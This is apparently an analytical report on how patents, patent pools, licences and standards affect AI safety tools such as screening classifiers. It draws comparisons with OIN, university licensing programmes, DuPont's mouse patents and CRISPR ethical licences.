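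OIN's agreement avoids much of this uncertainty. It defines a "claim" as a legal proceeding that alleges patent infringement, so a copyright suit doesn't trigger its termination clause. It also lets each member enforce the promises directly against the others. Someone who relied on OpenAI's pledge might persuade a court to hold OpenAI to it, but would first have to argue about what OpenAI had promised.

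OpenAI's pledge is still useful to a small developer, because suing a start-up for using a safeguard would embarrass a company that has publicly promised restraint. OpenAI could easily make the pledge much more useful by listing the events that would release it from the promise.

### Price and reach

Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, called SAIL's price inhibiting. Brock predicted that it would keep SAIL mainly American, whereas OIN grew large because it was free. Brock also questioned why the founders hadn't extended OIN, which already had thousands of members.

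OIN compares less favourably with SAIL than it used to, because it started charging in 2026. But large enterprises pay the most and small organisations still pay nothing, OIN's chief executive, Keith Bergelt, told FOSS Force (2026). The lowest paying tier starts at $10 million in revenue. SAIL has a standard price of $25,000, with possible discounts for early-stage companies. A fixed fee like this matters far more to a five-person company that makes safety classifiers than to Microsoft.

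That small company would also get less for its money. Patent owners usually sue companies that can pay, so it already faces little risk of a lawsuit, and a licence that may exclude its main product is worth little. Free membership for safety non-profits, universities and small toolmakers would cost SAIL hardly anything, and a few of them might contribute patents that matter more to safety than most of IBM's.

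All nine members were North American in April. SAIL is open to any company that accepts its terms, except those on certain US government lists of restricted parties. Asked about Chinese developers, Biel said SAIL hadn't ruled them out but was wary of companies that "might have a history of not respecting IP rights".

Castro found it notable that SAIL had no Chinese members. Without SAIL, American developers might spend time suing one another while their Chinese competitors did not. Yehua Zhang, a technology lawyer who practises in China, has urged the Chinese government to set up a similar domestic pool for foundation-model patents.

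Two separate networks would reduce lawsuits within each country but wouldn't help a developer that sells in both. An American company would need permission to use a safeguard patented in China in products it sells there, and a Chinese developer would likewise need permission from SAIL's members to use their patented safeguards in the US. To avoid this, either company could leave the safeguard out of the version it sells abroad.

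## A proposed patent pool for trustworthy AI

SAIL's licence leaves out user applications and models built for a particular field, so it does little for a start-up that makes an AI tutor or a diagnostic tool. In a March 2026 study commissioned by the Japan Patent Office, the Turkish lawyer Kasap proposes a patent pool for such companies, called the Building Trustworthy AI pool. Owners would contribute patents on inventions that make AI more accurate, less biased, safer, more secure, more robust or easier for people to oversee. Small companies could license these patents at "a reasonable price" to help them comply with new AI rules.

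The strictest of those rules are in the EU AI Act, which treats self-driving cars and AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. The Act also applies to Japanese and American companies that sell such products in the EU. Kasap cites a 2021 EU study, which estimated that a company with up to 100 employees would spend €264,000 to €401,450 to set up and maintain a quality management system. A patent licence wouldn't reduce that cost much, because a quality management system consists mainly of procedures, records and checks. The pool could help more with the technical requirements, by letting a small company use a method that somebody else has already worked out.

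### What would go into the pool

To find out whether suitable patents exist, Kasap searched for patents and applications in Japan, Europe and the United States by keyword. Kasap also interviewed eleven legal and technical experts, four from Japan and seven from overseas. The example pool has one entry for each aim, including these:

| Aim | Patent or application |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | Toyota Industries' travel method for automated guided vehicles |
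| Accuracy | AI-assisted diagnosis of autism |
| Security | Detection of intruders in a vehicle's computer systems |
| Bias | Fujitsu's method for reducing bias in a machine-learning pipeline |
| Ethical alignment | Guardrails based on comparisons with similar scenarios |

A second list covers particular uses of AI. One entry, which Kasap files under "jailbreaking", is a system to prevent the misuse of large foundation models. It has much the same purpose as the imaginary developer's screening classifier. Other entries have little to do with safety, such as one for predicting which employees will take leave.

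The searches show that companies are trying to patent inventions in these areas, but not whether the inventions work better than free alternatives or whether their owners would contribute them to the pool.

Kasap wants the pool to offer packages of patents for fields such as education, legal services, finance and e-commerce, because an AI tutor and a warehouse vehicle need different inventions. A customer could also choose individual patents.

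### Several ways to meet a standard

Most modern pools contain standard-essential patents. Kasap concluded that the new AI standards probably won't produce many of these. A phone and a mobile network have to use the same method to exchange a signal, but an AI safety standard usually describes a result and lets each company choose how to achieve it.

This conclusion rests mainly on interviews with two people: Hiroshi Takahashi, a patent attorney at Panasonic's intellectual-property company, and Yoshiki Seo, a standardisation officer at a Japanese national research institute. Two interviews are weak evidence for an industry-wide forecast, but their reasoning fits what developers already do. Meta and OpenAI, for example, built safety classifiers that work quite differently. Takahashi also expected companies to keep AI techniques secret to stay competitive, and a patent pool can't license techniques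 that were never patented.

Patent databases don't settle the question. At a Tokyo trade fair, Kasap saw demonstrations of two search tools for standard-essential patents. A search for "AI" returned 6,116 possible results in one and 44,359 in the other. This sevenfold difference suggests that the totals depend heavily on how each tool searches.

AI products will still need essential patents on older technology. A self-driving car, for example, may use 5G to receive warnings from other vehicles. Avanci, the pool that refused Continental a licence, charges carmakers $32 per car for 5G patents. Kasap objects that the royalty is the same for a car driven for an hour a day as for a taxi that runs around the clock, and proposes basing it on actual use.

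If there were nine private cars for every taxi, and Avanci charged by the hour while still collecting an average of $32 per car, a private car would owe about $10 and a taxi about $233. That seems fairer to the private owner. But Kasap also argues that self-driving cars need constant connections to operate safely, and an hourly fee would give a taxi company a reason to disconnect. The patent owners would also need usage data, which raises privacy concerns for products such as a patient's glucose monitor. Kasap makes this proposal for connectivity patents and doesn't extend it to the trustworthy-AI pool.

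### Complements and substitutes

Two patents are *complements* if they cover separate parts of a technology and a company can use them together. They are *substitutes* if a company can choose one instead of the other. The imaginary developer's patent on training a classifier and a rival's patent on testing classifiers are complements. If the rival instead patents a different way of blocking the same prompts, the two companies' patents are substitutes.

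Screening classifiers probably already have substitutes. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Patent Protects AI Models from Data Security “Jailbreak”* describes a Microsoft patent application for a system that stops users from feeding a language model harmful inputs. The jailbreaking entry on Kasap's list has a similar aim. If the two systems work differently, a pool containing both would combine competing products.

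A pool of essential patents largely avoids this problem. If a company needs every patent to follow the standard, none of them can replace another, so an expert only has to compare each patent with the standard. But if a company can meet the standard using any one of methods A, B and C, the patents on those methods are substitutes, and a pool that collects "patents for meeting the standard" could easily include them all. Its experts would then have to compare the patents with one another. A pool of 200 patents contains 19,900 pairs, although sorting the patents by task would quickly rule out most of them.

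Antitrust authorities distinguish complementary patents from substitutes because pooling complements tends to lower prices and pooling substitutes tends to raise them. Suppose there are two patent owners and many start-ups. Each start-up values permission to use what the patents cover at between nothing and $12,000, with all values equally common, and issuing a licence costs nothing.

| Patents | Owners set prices separately | Pool sets one price |
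| --- | --- | --- |
| Complements: a start-up needs both | $8,000 for the two; a third of start-ups buy | $6,000 for the two; half of start-ups buy |
| Substitutes: either one is enough | Close to nothing; almost all start-ups buy | $6,000; half of start-ups buy |

When the patents are complements and the owners set prices separately, each charges $4,000. Neither could earn more by changing only its own price, but each ignores the sales the other loses when it charges more. A pool's price takes those lost sales into account. Both the owners and the start-ups gain from the pool, which earns an average of $3,000 per start-up, counting those that don't buy, compared with $2,667 for the two owners combined when they price separately.

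When two patents are substitutes, each owner can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so competition drives the price towards zero. Pooling them ends that competition and has the same effect as a price-fixing agreement.

A pool can also harm patent owners outside it. A start-up whose licence package already includes one way of blocking dangerous prompts has little reason to pay an outsider for another, even a slightly better one.

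### Kasap's safeguards

Kasap accepts that flexible AI standards make substitutes more likely and proposes five safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Independent technical experts check that patents are complements | Keep competing methods out of the pool |
| Owners remain free to license their patents separately | Let a start-up go directly to an owner if the pool charges too much |
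| Customers can choose between packages | Spare an AI tutor company from paying for vehicle patents |
| Customers get discounts on some packages | Pass on part of the savings from dealing with one licensor |
| Monitors watch for exclusionary conduct | Catch owners who try to shut out competitors |

Separate licensing is the most useful of these because it can work even when the experts make a mistake. If the pool charged $6,000 for two substitutes, either owner could offer its own patent for $5,000 and win customers. But the owners might choose not to, since both would share the pool's income, so the pool would still need the experts.

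Discounts can work against the others. If one patent costs $5,000 and a package of ten costs $5,100, almost every customer will take the package. An outsider with a better version of one of the ten inventions will then struggle to sell it.

Kasap's longer list of measures would also stop competitors from using the pool to agree on prices, output or customers for their products. Newcomers would have a right to a licence if they couldn't get the technology any other way. Without such a right, a pool can shut newcomers out. Ten makers of pachinko gambling machines in Japan pooled their patents and refused to license outsiders, and in 1997 the country's competition authority found that they had unlawfully blocked companies from entering the market.

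Kasap nevertheless expects Japanese companies to be receptive, because they often cross-license patents and form alliances. But the interviews suggested that people in Japan mostly think of pools as a way to license essential patents, partly because they worry about competition law.

### The universities' pool

Japanese and EU guidelines allow pools of non-essential patents if the benefits to competition are clear. The United States traditionally approved only pools of essential patents, but it made an exception for the University Technology Licensing Program, which Kasap cites as a precedent.

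Fifteen universities, including Columbia, Harvard and Yale, set up the University Technology Licensing Program to license patents on self-driving vehicles, connected devices and large-scale data processing. A company might need hundreds of patents to build a useful product in these fields, and one university rarely had enough of them to interest a buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *University Technology Licensing Program Business Review Request* (2021), a letter to the programme's lawyers, concluded that the programme was unlikely to harm competition.

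The programme defined substitutes narrowly, as patents that offer different technical ways of performing the same task, so a package could include two kinds of sensor even if a carmaker might choose between them. The department accepted this partly because the programme would license only a small fraction of the patents in these fields, leaving plenty of competing technology outside. If a package included substitutes by mistake, a customer with good evidence of this could license both and pay for one.

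An AI safety pool could use the same test, but the result would depend heavily on how it defined a "task". A classifier that screens prompts and a better way of training a chatbot to refuse are substitutes if the task is "stop a chatbot from helping to build weapons", but not if "screen a prompt" and "train a model" are separate tasks. The narrower definition makes more sense here because many developers would want both techniques, since one can catch what the other misses.

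The universities' arrangement was riskier than Kasap's in one respect, because they had to license their contributed patents exclusively through the programme, apart from research uses and a few patents that turned out to be substitutes. The U.S. Department of Justice allowed this because companies were unlikely to license the patents otherwise, and because the programme had spent money on finding patents that worked well together. Customers could also pick individual patents from a menu.

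Universities don't make cars or sensors, so they had no reason to raise a competing manufacturer's costs. Companies on Kasap's list might have such a reason. Fujitsu, for example, sells AI services, so charging a start-up a high licence fee could protect its own sales. The department said it had not assessed whether the same structure would be harmless in another context.

The programme's formula for sharing income would also need to change. It divided 15% equally among the universities and another 20% by the number of patent families each contributed. A safety pool that paid by the number of patents would reward a company for splitting one modest invention into several applications.

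Physics Today's *Universities seek to ease the technology licensing process* (2021) reported that the programme had not issued any licences by the end of July 2021, more than six months after the department's approval letter. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expected the programme to demand money for weak software patents and worried that small companies would suffer. Orin Herskowitz of Columbia replied that it was mainly for large technology firms, though Walsh pointed out that it had made no binding promise not to pursue small ones. RPX's *DOJ Clears University Technology Licensing Program* reported that one university had meanwhile started suing separately over collaborative robots.

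Kasap's study, almost five years later, relies on the programme's legal approval and cites no licences sold by the programme. The approval is good evidence that a pool of non-essential patents can be lawful in the United States, but not that companies will pay for a licence from one. Small companies may be even harder to persuade. Shawn Ambwani of Unified Patents, which works to deter lawsuits by firms that only own patents, told Physics Today that universities were unlikely to pursue small companies. A start-up would therefore probably want code or technical help as well as a licence.

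### The standards behind the EU AI Act

If a company's high-risk system follows *harmonised standards*, regulators presume that it meets the EU AI Act requirements those standards cover. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The company may use another method, but it then has to prove compliance without that presumption.

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards through a joint committee. By 3 December 2025 they had published sixteen AI documents, according to Kasap. They adopted thirteen of these from the international bodies ISO and IEC, on subjects such as terminology, data quality and risk management. Eighteen more European documents were in preparation for the Act. The timetable put votes on the cybersecurity and quality-management standards in July 2026, followed by risk management in September. Votes on the accuracy and robustness standard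 and the bias standard were due in February and March 2027. Until the text of those last two standards is final, nobody can say which patents they will require.

ISO and IEC share the ITU's patent policy, which lets a patent owner offer a free licence, offer a licence on FRAND terms, or refuse to license. Motorola chose FRAND terms for its video patents. CEN and CENELEC give owners the same three choices under their own common patent policy, for which CEN-CENELEC (2019) published guidelines. Unlike the W3C, none of these bodies expects a free licence by default. An owner that charges nothing can still set other reasonable terms, such as reciprocity.

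CEN-CENELEC's *Patents and Standards* explains that the best technology for a standard is often patented, particularly where products have to work together. Standards bodies generally don't check whether the patents that owners declare are essential to a standard. A start-up could therefore learn from a declaration on an AI standard whom to ask for a licence, but not whether it needed one.

### When a rule leaves only one technique

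A licensing promise matters little unless a rule stops companies from choosing another method, which could happen with safety tools in several ways.

Most obviously, the rule could name a method, though regulators have good reason to avoid naming one for screening classifiers while attackers keep adapting.

Tests are a more likely source of essential patents. Scores from different developers are comparable only if everybody runs the same test in the same way. The European committee is working on evaluation methods for language processing and computer vision. If one of those standards required a patented way of grading answers, developers following it couldn't substitute their own. The imaginary developer could then need a licence for its test software, even though it didn't need one for its classifier.

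Cost can also leave a company without a realistic choice. Kasap distinguishes technically essential patents from *commercially essential* ones, which a company could avoid in theory but not at an acceptable cost or level of performance. The presumption in the EU AI Act can make a patent commercially essential. If proving compliance by another route would cost a start-up an extra €50,000, the owner of a patent on the standard route could charge nearly that much, even for an invention that was barely better than the alternative. A FRAND promise made before the standard was final would help the start-up resist this hold-up.

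Governments can also write technical rules without going through a standards body. If those rules only require procedures, such as having a safety team review each new model, patents will hardly matter. If they require a particular test or safeguard that is patented, the patent owner may never have promised anyone a licence, and the government would have to obtain that promise before the rules took effect.

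Car safety already has a legal requirement that depends on patents. EU law requires new types of car to have eCall, a system that contacts the emergency services automatically after a serious crash. Avanci's patent licence for eCall alone costs $3 per car, or $30 million for ten million cars. HP and Dell could disable a video format to avoid its royalty, but a carmaker can't leave out eCall. The royalty therefore doesn't reduce use of the safeguard, but the carmaker loses its best bargaining position, which is to do without the invention.

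## Where patent holders and safety researchers want different things

A carmaker that has to install eCall cares mainly about the price of the licence, but researchers who need a patented tool often care more about the other terms, such as whether they can share it with colleagues and who profits from discoveries made with it. Biologists fought the chemical company DuPont over such terms for most of the 1990s, and economists later measured how relaxing them affected research.

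### DuPont's mice

In the 1980s biologists found several ways to alter particular genes in mice, which they use to study human disease. Three of the methods became standard tools, and all three had patents:

- **Knock-out** mice lack a chosen gene. Mario Capecchi and collaborators developed the method at the University of Utah.
- **OncoMice** carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. Philip Leder developed them at Harvard with some funding from DuPont, which got an exclusive licence to the patents.
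- **Cre-lox** mice let researchers switch off a gene in a single organ or tissue. DuPont's own scientists invented the method.

Utah's patent was never a problem for academics because nobody enforced it against them (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2010, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*). The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, supplied knock-out mice at roughly the cost of breeding them.

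DuPont required laboratories to take a licence to use the mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) reports that laboratories had to update DuPont on their progress every year and could not freely pass mice to other academics. DuPont also claimed a reach-through royalty on any commercial product that researchers developed with the mice.

Very few universities signed. Some researchers got Cre-lox mice informally from colleagues, who often wanted to be named as co-authors in return, but this broke most universities' rules. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe DuPont's patents. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director announced that the laboratory would supply OncoMice without a licence, but many researchers feared being sued for using them, especially for applied work.

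DuPont was an extreme case of a wider problem. A working group at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, found that licence terms were increasingly getting in the way of sharing research tools. The two sides sometimes couldn't agree on fair terms or took too long to negotiate.

NIH eventually negotiated two agreements with DuPont. NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) let NIH scientists and NIH-funded institutions use the Cre-lox patent for non-commercial research at no cost. It excluded work on plants, the creation of libraries of altered mouse stem cells, and work for a company's direct benefit. A company that received a mouse from NIH had to buy its own licence from DuPont. DuPont could ask NIH for free samples of the materials NIH researchers made. NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) set similar terms for OncoMice. DuPont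 gave up its reach-through claims on academic research but could still charge companies.

### What happened when the terms changed

Murray and colleagues treated the agreements as a natural experiment. They collected 2,171 papers published between 1987 and 1998 that each introduced a new mouse. Of these, 130 described Cre-lox mice or OncoMice, which the agreements covered. The other 2,041 described knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations, which the agreements did not affect.

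The economists then counted citations to each of the 2,171 papers up to 2006. They compared how citations changed for the 130 papers and for the rest over the same years. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, filters out anything that affected both groups, such as growing interest in mouse genetics. It can still mislead if citations to the two groups were already following different trends, but the economists found no sign of that.

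| Citations per year to papers on the newly opened mice | Change relative to other mice |
| --- | --- |
| All citations | Up 30% |
| All citations, from about five years after the agreement | Up 43% |
| Senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | Up 38% |
| Senior authors who had | Up 13% (not statistically significant) |
| New research topics, measured by keywords | Up 26% |
| Topics already linked to the mouse | No significant change |

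Most of the growth therefore came from new researchers, and much of it involved new questions. Citing papers usually introduce fewer new topics as a mouse line ages. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows the rate of new topics rising again for Cre-lox mice and OncoMice after access improved.

Murray and colleagues add in the version published in 2016 that greater openness did not reduce the number of new engineered mice. This finding only partly reassures patent owners, because it shows that people kept making mice with DuPont's methods, but not that a company like DuPont would still pay to invent the next method.

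The agreements also changed the price, the reach-through claim, the reporting duty and the supply of mice at the same time. The Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing OncoMice, but it had no Cre-lox mice until 1998. Citations rose by 27% for OncoMice and 47% for Cre-lox mice. The gap suggests that physical access to the mice mattered as well as legal permission, but it could easily be chance because the sample included only 28 Cre-lox papers.

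### Mixed evidence from genes

Two studies of human genes seem to disagree about whether ownership holds back research. Celera, a company racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the genome, sold access to its data under contracts that restricted how customers could use it. Its rights over a gene lasted at most two years, ending when the public project sequenced the same gene. Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that these rights reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by roughly 20% to 30%.

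Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams studied gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). Companies tend to patent the genes that already look most valuable, so comparing patented genes with the rest would be misleading. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research or products.

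The results are compatible because a patent and a data contract restrict different things. Anyone can read a patented gene sequence in the published patent, whereas Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they saw the data. Knock-out mice were also patented, but researchers used them freely. How owners used their rights seems to have mattered more than whether they had a patent.

For AI, this suggests that withheld data could be a bigger obstacle than patents. The imaginary developer's prompt collection resembles Celera's database, and a free patent licence would not give researchers access to it. A patent on the developer's classifier need not do much harm if the developer leaves researchers alone, as Utah did. But if the developer demanded yearly reports and a share of any safeguard that others built with its test software, it could drive researchers away as DuPont did, even without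 an upfront fee.

The size of the mouse effect probably doesn't carry over to AI safety. A competent engineer can often reproduce a training method from a paper much faster than a biologist can make a genetically modified mouse, and can choose among several kinds of classifier. The biologists also weren't DuPont's competitors. Of the citing papers, 97.5% had at least one author at a public institution, but a lot of AI safety research takes place inside companies. A licence that was free only for non-commercial research would exclude those companies' researchers. It could also cause trouble for an academic who finds a flaw in a company's chatbot, since the company benefits directly from fixing it.

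### Four kinds of safety researcher

Safety researchers don't all want the same thing from a patent holder, and some of them hold patents themselves.

| Group | What they mainly want | How patents could get in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers inside a developer | Safer products, and permission to publish | A rival's patent could keep a good safeguard out of their employer's products |
| Academics | Freedom to study, modify and share tools | Restrictive terms could stop them from passing a tool to colleagues |
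| Independent evaluators | Access to models, and tests that developers can't train for | Someone could patent a grading method they need |
| Firms that sell safety tools | Income, and protection from copying | A large developer could countersue with its own patents |

The sharpest disagreement over payment may be between researchers. An academic with a salary and a grant loses little by giving a method away. A ten-person company that sells a screening classifier could lose its whole business if a large developer copied the classifier, so it may want a patent more than the large developer does. A rule that all safety patents must be free would suit the academic and the large developer but hurt the small company.

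Patent holders and safety researchers mostly want the same thing on **defence against lawsuits**. If a developer patents a safeguard to deter rivals from suing and licenses it to everyone for free, researchers lose very little. Everyone in the table also benefits when a method can't end up with a firm whose only business is owning patents. Interests diverge when a company changes hands or runs short of money, because its managers may then decide to charge for the licence. Researchers therefore have more reason than the company to want a licence that nobody can withdraw.

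Safety researchers usually hope their work will be widely adopted, and their employers partly want this too. A developer whose classifier becomes popular gains a good reputation and new hires who already know its tools. But the developer may also want a lead over rivals, since advertising the safest chatbot could win it business customers. Waiting six months before sharing would preserve some of that lead, but users of other chatbots would have to wait for the safety improvement. As the carmakers' agreement showed, taking away the lead entirely can weaken the motive to invent.

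Researchers need publication and credit for their careers. A patent names the inventors, but hiring committees mostly look at papers. Filing a patent application first should delay a paper only by the time it takes to prepare the application, which might be a few weeks, and a company may be more willing to let its staff publish once it has filed. Researchers have much more to fear from an employer that chooses secrecy, because they may not be able to publish at all.

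Independent evaluators need to keep their held-out test items secret, yet they ask developers to be open about their models. A developer might reasonably object to a grade it can't check, though this dispute has little to do with patents. The evaluator could publish the grading method and a sample of old questions and keep only the current questions secret, which is close to what MLCommons does.

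### The right to experiment

US patent law has an exemption for experiments, but it covers almost no professional research. The physicist John Madey sued Duke University because, after he left, it kept using equipment in a laser laboratory there on which he owned patents. The trial judge sided with Duke because its purposes were academic.

In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit rejected this view of the exemption as too broad. It held that the exemption protects only people who use an invention "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court reasoned that research educates students, raises a university's status and attracts grants, so it is part of the university's "legitimate business" even if it has no commercial application. Duke's non-profit status was not decisive. The court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether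 Duke was liable.

*Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (Saunders, 2003) says the experimental use exemption was meant to cover activities such as testing whether a device works as claimed and re-creating a process to observe its effects. A safety researcher who doubts a rival's claims about its classifier would want to do both. After *Madey*, anyone who does this for a living in the United States probably can't rely on the exemption, including academics, independent evaluators and employees of competing companies. British law is more generous and exempts experiments that relate to the subject of the invention.

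Patents rarely matter when a researcher only sends prompts to a rival's chatbot, because the company has agreed to let customers use it. The company's terms of service are a more likely obstacle. Patents become an issue when the researcher builds a copy of a patented safeguard, for example to test whether it still works on a different model or whether its reported detection rate is exaggerated.

A patent owner has little to gain from suing a university over a small experiment, since the damages would be low and the publicity bad. University lawyers may still advise against the experiment, as the biologists found.

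A patent owner could seek payment for an official US government safety test but couldn't block it. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021), in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, explain that the US government can use any patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays reasonable compensation. The same law can protect a private company that uses the invention for the government with the government's consent.

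A developer could solve the problem for everyone else by adding a research clause to its licence. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that owns important patents on gene editing, has a useful model. According to the Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*, universities, other non-profits and government agencies don't need a written licence for internal research. They can even accept company sponsorship, provided that:

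- the main aim is to advance research;
- the institution plans to publish the results and has the right to do so;
- the institution owns any patents that come out of the work.

These conditions would suit an academic who studies jailbreaks with a grant from an AI developer. A clause for AI safety would also have to cover commercial evaluators and researchers at rival developers, whom the Broad asks to take a licence. It should also say that researchers can publish unfavourable results without the patent owner's approval.

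### Publishing so that nobody can patent

Publishing a method to keep it free, a tactic known as *defensive publication*, is cheap, but a careless publication may not block much.

A single publication can rule out a patent claim only if it describes everything in the claim, clearly enough for a skilled reader to carry it out. If the imaginary developer announces only that its classifier "monitors the model's internal activity", a rival could still patent a specific way of doing that. The developer would block far more claims by publishing a paper that explains which signals the classifier reads, how it was trained and when it raises an alarm. Describing a few variations would also make it easier to reject a patent on a small improvement as obvious.

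The patent examiner also has to find the publication and read it the same way. The US patent office upheld Eolas's web patent despite earlier publications the W3C had submitted. Dated papers and code in well-known repositories are easiest to find and hardest to dispute.

| | Publish the method | Patent it and license it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Close to nothing | Lawyers, filing fees and maintenance fees |
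| Blocks later patents on the same method | Yes, if the description is complete | Yes, once the office publishes the application |
| Helps the owner countersue | No | Yes, if the licence allows it |
| Lets the owner set conditions | No | Yes |
| Lets the owner charge later | No, apart from a short grace period in some countries | Yes, unless the licence is irrevocable |

The last row explains much of the difference in preferences. A company's lawyers may value the option to charge later, but a researcher who wants others to rely on the method may prefer that nobody has that option.

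Neither publishing nor patenting suits a method that attackers could exploit if they knew the details. A full account of how a classifier spots disguised requests for nerve-agent recipes might teach people to disguise them better, and a patent application would reveal much the same information. The developer might reasonably withhold those details from the public and share them privately with other developers.

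### Who pays for upkeep

Unlike a published method, a working tool needs maintenance, because attackers invent new jailbreaks, models change, and old test questions turn up in training data. A classifier that nobody updates can give its users false confidence.

The Jackson Laboratory could charge for each knock-out mouse, but not for permission to use the method, because every new user needed a live animal. Extra copies of software cost almost nothing, so the closest equivalent in AI is a paid service, such as running a test on somebody's model or adapting a classifier to a new language. Charging only for the service keeps the tool free for people who can run it themselves.

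Suppose that maintaining a free set of safety tests costs $600,000 a year, made up of $250,000 for each of two engineers, including overheads, and $100,000 for computing. The Shared AI License Foundation's nine fees of $25,000 total $225,000. It would need 24 such fees to cover the tests, even if it had no other expenses.

Each possible funder has a weakness. A developer will usually maintain a tool only as long as its own staff use it. Academic grants run out, and the student who wrote the code graduates. A government institute can fund a tool for longer, but its budget depends on politics. An evaluator could charge the developers it tests, but this would make it somewhat less independent, since a developer that dislikes its grades can stop paying.

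A firm that sells a classifier has a strong reason to keep it working. Royalties could pay for that upkeep, but a patent owner has no duty to spend them on it and may own only the patent, not the software. Developers that want a maintained tool should therefore pay for maintenance directly, under a contract that specifies how often the supplier must update it.

### Forbidding harmful uses

Some patent owners oppose free licensing because they want to be paid. A more principled objection is that an owner who gives up control of a patent can no longer use it to stop people from misusing the invention. Some biologists have used patents to prevent such misuse.

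CRISPR is a tool for editing genes in almost any organism. The Broad Institute's chief business officer, Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, lists three things that its agricultural licensees may not do with the technology:

- create *gene drives*, which spread an altered gene rapidly through a wild species and could disrupt ecosystems;
- make sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones every year;
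- modify tobacco, except for basic research or to manufacture other products.

The Broad also refuses to license the technology for editing human embryos or making other changes that children would inherit. Even with these limits, the institute has issued more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014.

*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) argues that ethical restrictions in patent licences have advantages over waiting for a law. A patent owner can act quickly and alone, and often understands the technology best. Courts can enforce a licence, but not most professional guidelines. The restrictions also expire with the patent, which gives lawmakers time to think without permanently limiting their options. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist, planned to go further by enforcing gene-drive patents against academics who didn't disclose their research plans and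 the safety issues those plans raised.

Some safety tools could do harm if misused. A government could use the imaginary developer's screening method to block criticism of its leaders instead of requests for weapons. Software that automates attacks on a chatbot helps criminals as well as testers. A field-of-use restriction against censorship or unauthorised attacks would therefore have a sensible purpose.

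Forbidding misuse in a patent license might not have much effect, because the patent owner would have to find the violations itself. That is harder with a classifier running on private servers than with a gene-edited crop, which the owner can buy and test. A government is also unlikely to limit its censorship because of a foreign company's patent. Criminals already risk prison and won't worry about a patent suit.

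The history of CRISPR isn't encouraging about the use of patent licences to prevent misuse. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, in defiance of ethical guidelines. The Broad Institute's refusal to license such work didn't stop him. The Chinese authorities punished him, according to *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021). Licence terms are much better at restraining a company like Monsanto, which signed a contract with the Broad and has a lot to lose.

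### Demanding safety in return

An owner could also ask licensees to do something good. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose a safety licence modelled on the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL is a *share-alike* licence, meaning that anyone who distributes software containing GPL code must release the whole program on the same terms, so the condition spreads to every later program that uses the code.

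Vendrov and Kozak would replace "free software" with a property such as "audited by an AI safety organisation". Since most AI research builds on existing code and models, they hope the condition would reach the developers of the most powerful systems. Their licence would combine broad principles with specific duties. A committee of respected safety and policy experts could judge violations, perhaps with an automated test, with the courts as a last resort.

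The GPL relies on copyright, so a company can avoid it by writing its own code. One commenter on the post argued that large companies take great care to avoid GPL software and have the engineers to replace it. With a patent, a company that rewrote the classifier from scratch would still need permission to use the patented method. This is probably the best argument for patenting a safeguard that the owner intends to give away.

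Vendrov answered that companies would accept safety conditions much more easily than the GPL's, since they could keep their software proprietary and would face only a small overhead. This is true of a clear condition that adds little overhead, but less true of a licence that updates automatically as researchers invent new safety measures, because a company would be promising to follow rules that nobody has written yet. Vendrov and Kozak acknowledge that a strict version of this clause could deter companies. Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn the broad principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to tell whether a company was complying.

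A licence condition can be clear and still attract mainly the companies that need it least. Suppose the imaginary developer licenses its classifier for free to anyone who pays for a yearly safety audit, which costs $500,000. A careful rival that already has an audit loses nothing by accepting. A careless rival without one will accept only if the classifier is worth $500,000 a year more to it than a free alternative, and often it won't be.

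Refusing to license a safeguard also has different consequences from refusing to license CRISPR. If the Broad refuses a licence for a gene drive and the refusal works, probably nobody releases one. If a developer refuses to license a safeguard to a careless company, the company may release its chatbot with a worse safeguard or none. The public would be safer if the developer dropped the condition.

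Safety conditions make more sense on something that a careless company wants for reasons other than safety, such as a method that halves the cost of training a model. Withholding that method doesn't remove anyone's protection, and the saving could easily exceed the cost of an audit. Vendrov and Kozak's proposal covers AI code and models in general, so it could work this way. But the owner of such a method would give up far more money. Guerrini and colleagues note that ethical restrictions reduce a licence's value, and that an institution with a lot at stake may not want to "play ethicist".

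### Who should make the rules

Even conditions that work raise a legitimacy problem, because a patent owner answers to its shareholders or trustees rather than to the people its rules affect. Scheinerman and Sherkow warn that private limits on gene editing could "rapidly reverse themselves". A new chief executive could drop them without asking anyone. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* adds that an owner could use the same power for unethical ends, and that private rules might make lawmakers feel less urgency to pass public ones.

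These objections apply more strongly to AI developers than to the Broad, a non-profit that doesn't sell seeds. If a leading developer wrote safety conditions for its competitors, it could choose ones that it already met and they didn't. For example, requiring a safety team of 100 people would sound responsible but exclude start-ups.

Shobita Parthasarathy has proposed that governments decide, using the patent system to control gene editing with guidance from an advisory committee. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* considers this more legitimate than leaving the decision to patent owners, but slower and still not very democratic for people in other countries. A group of AI developers could adopt a modest version by letting an outside body with no products of its own write the licensing conditions.

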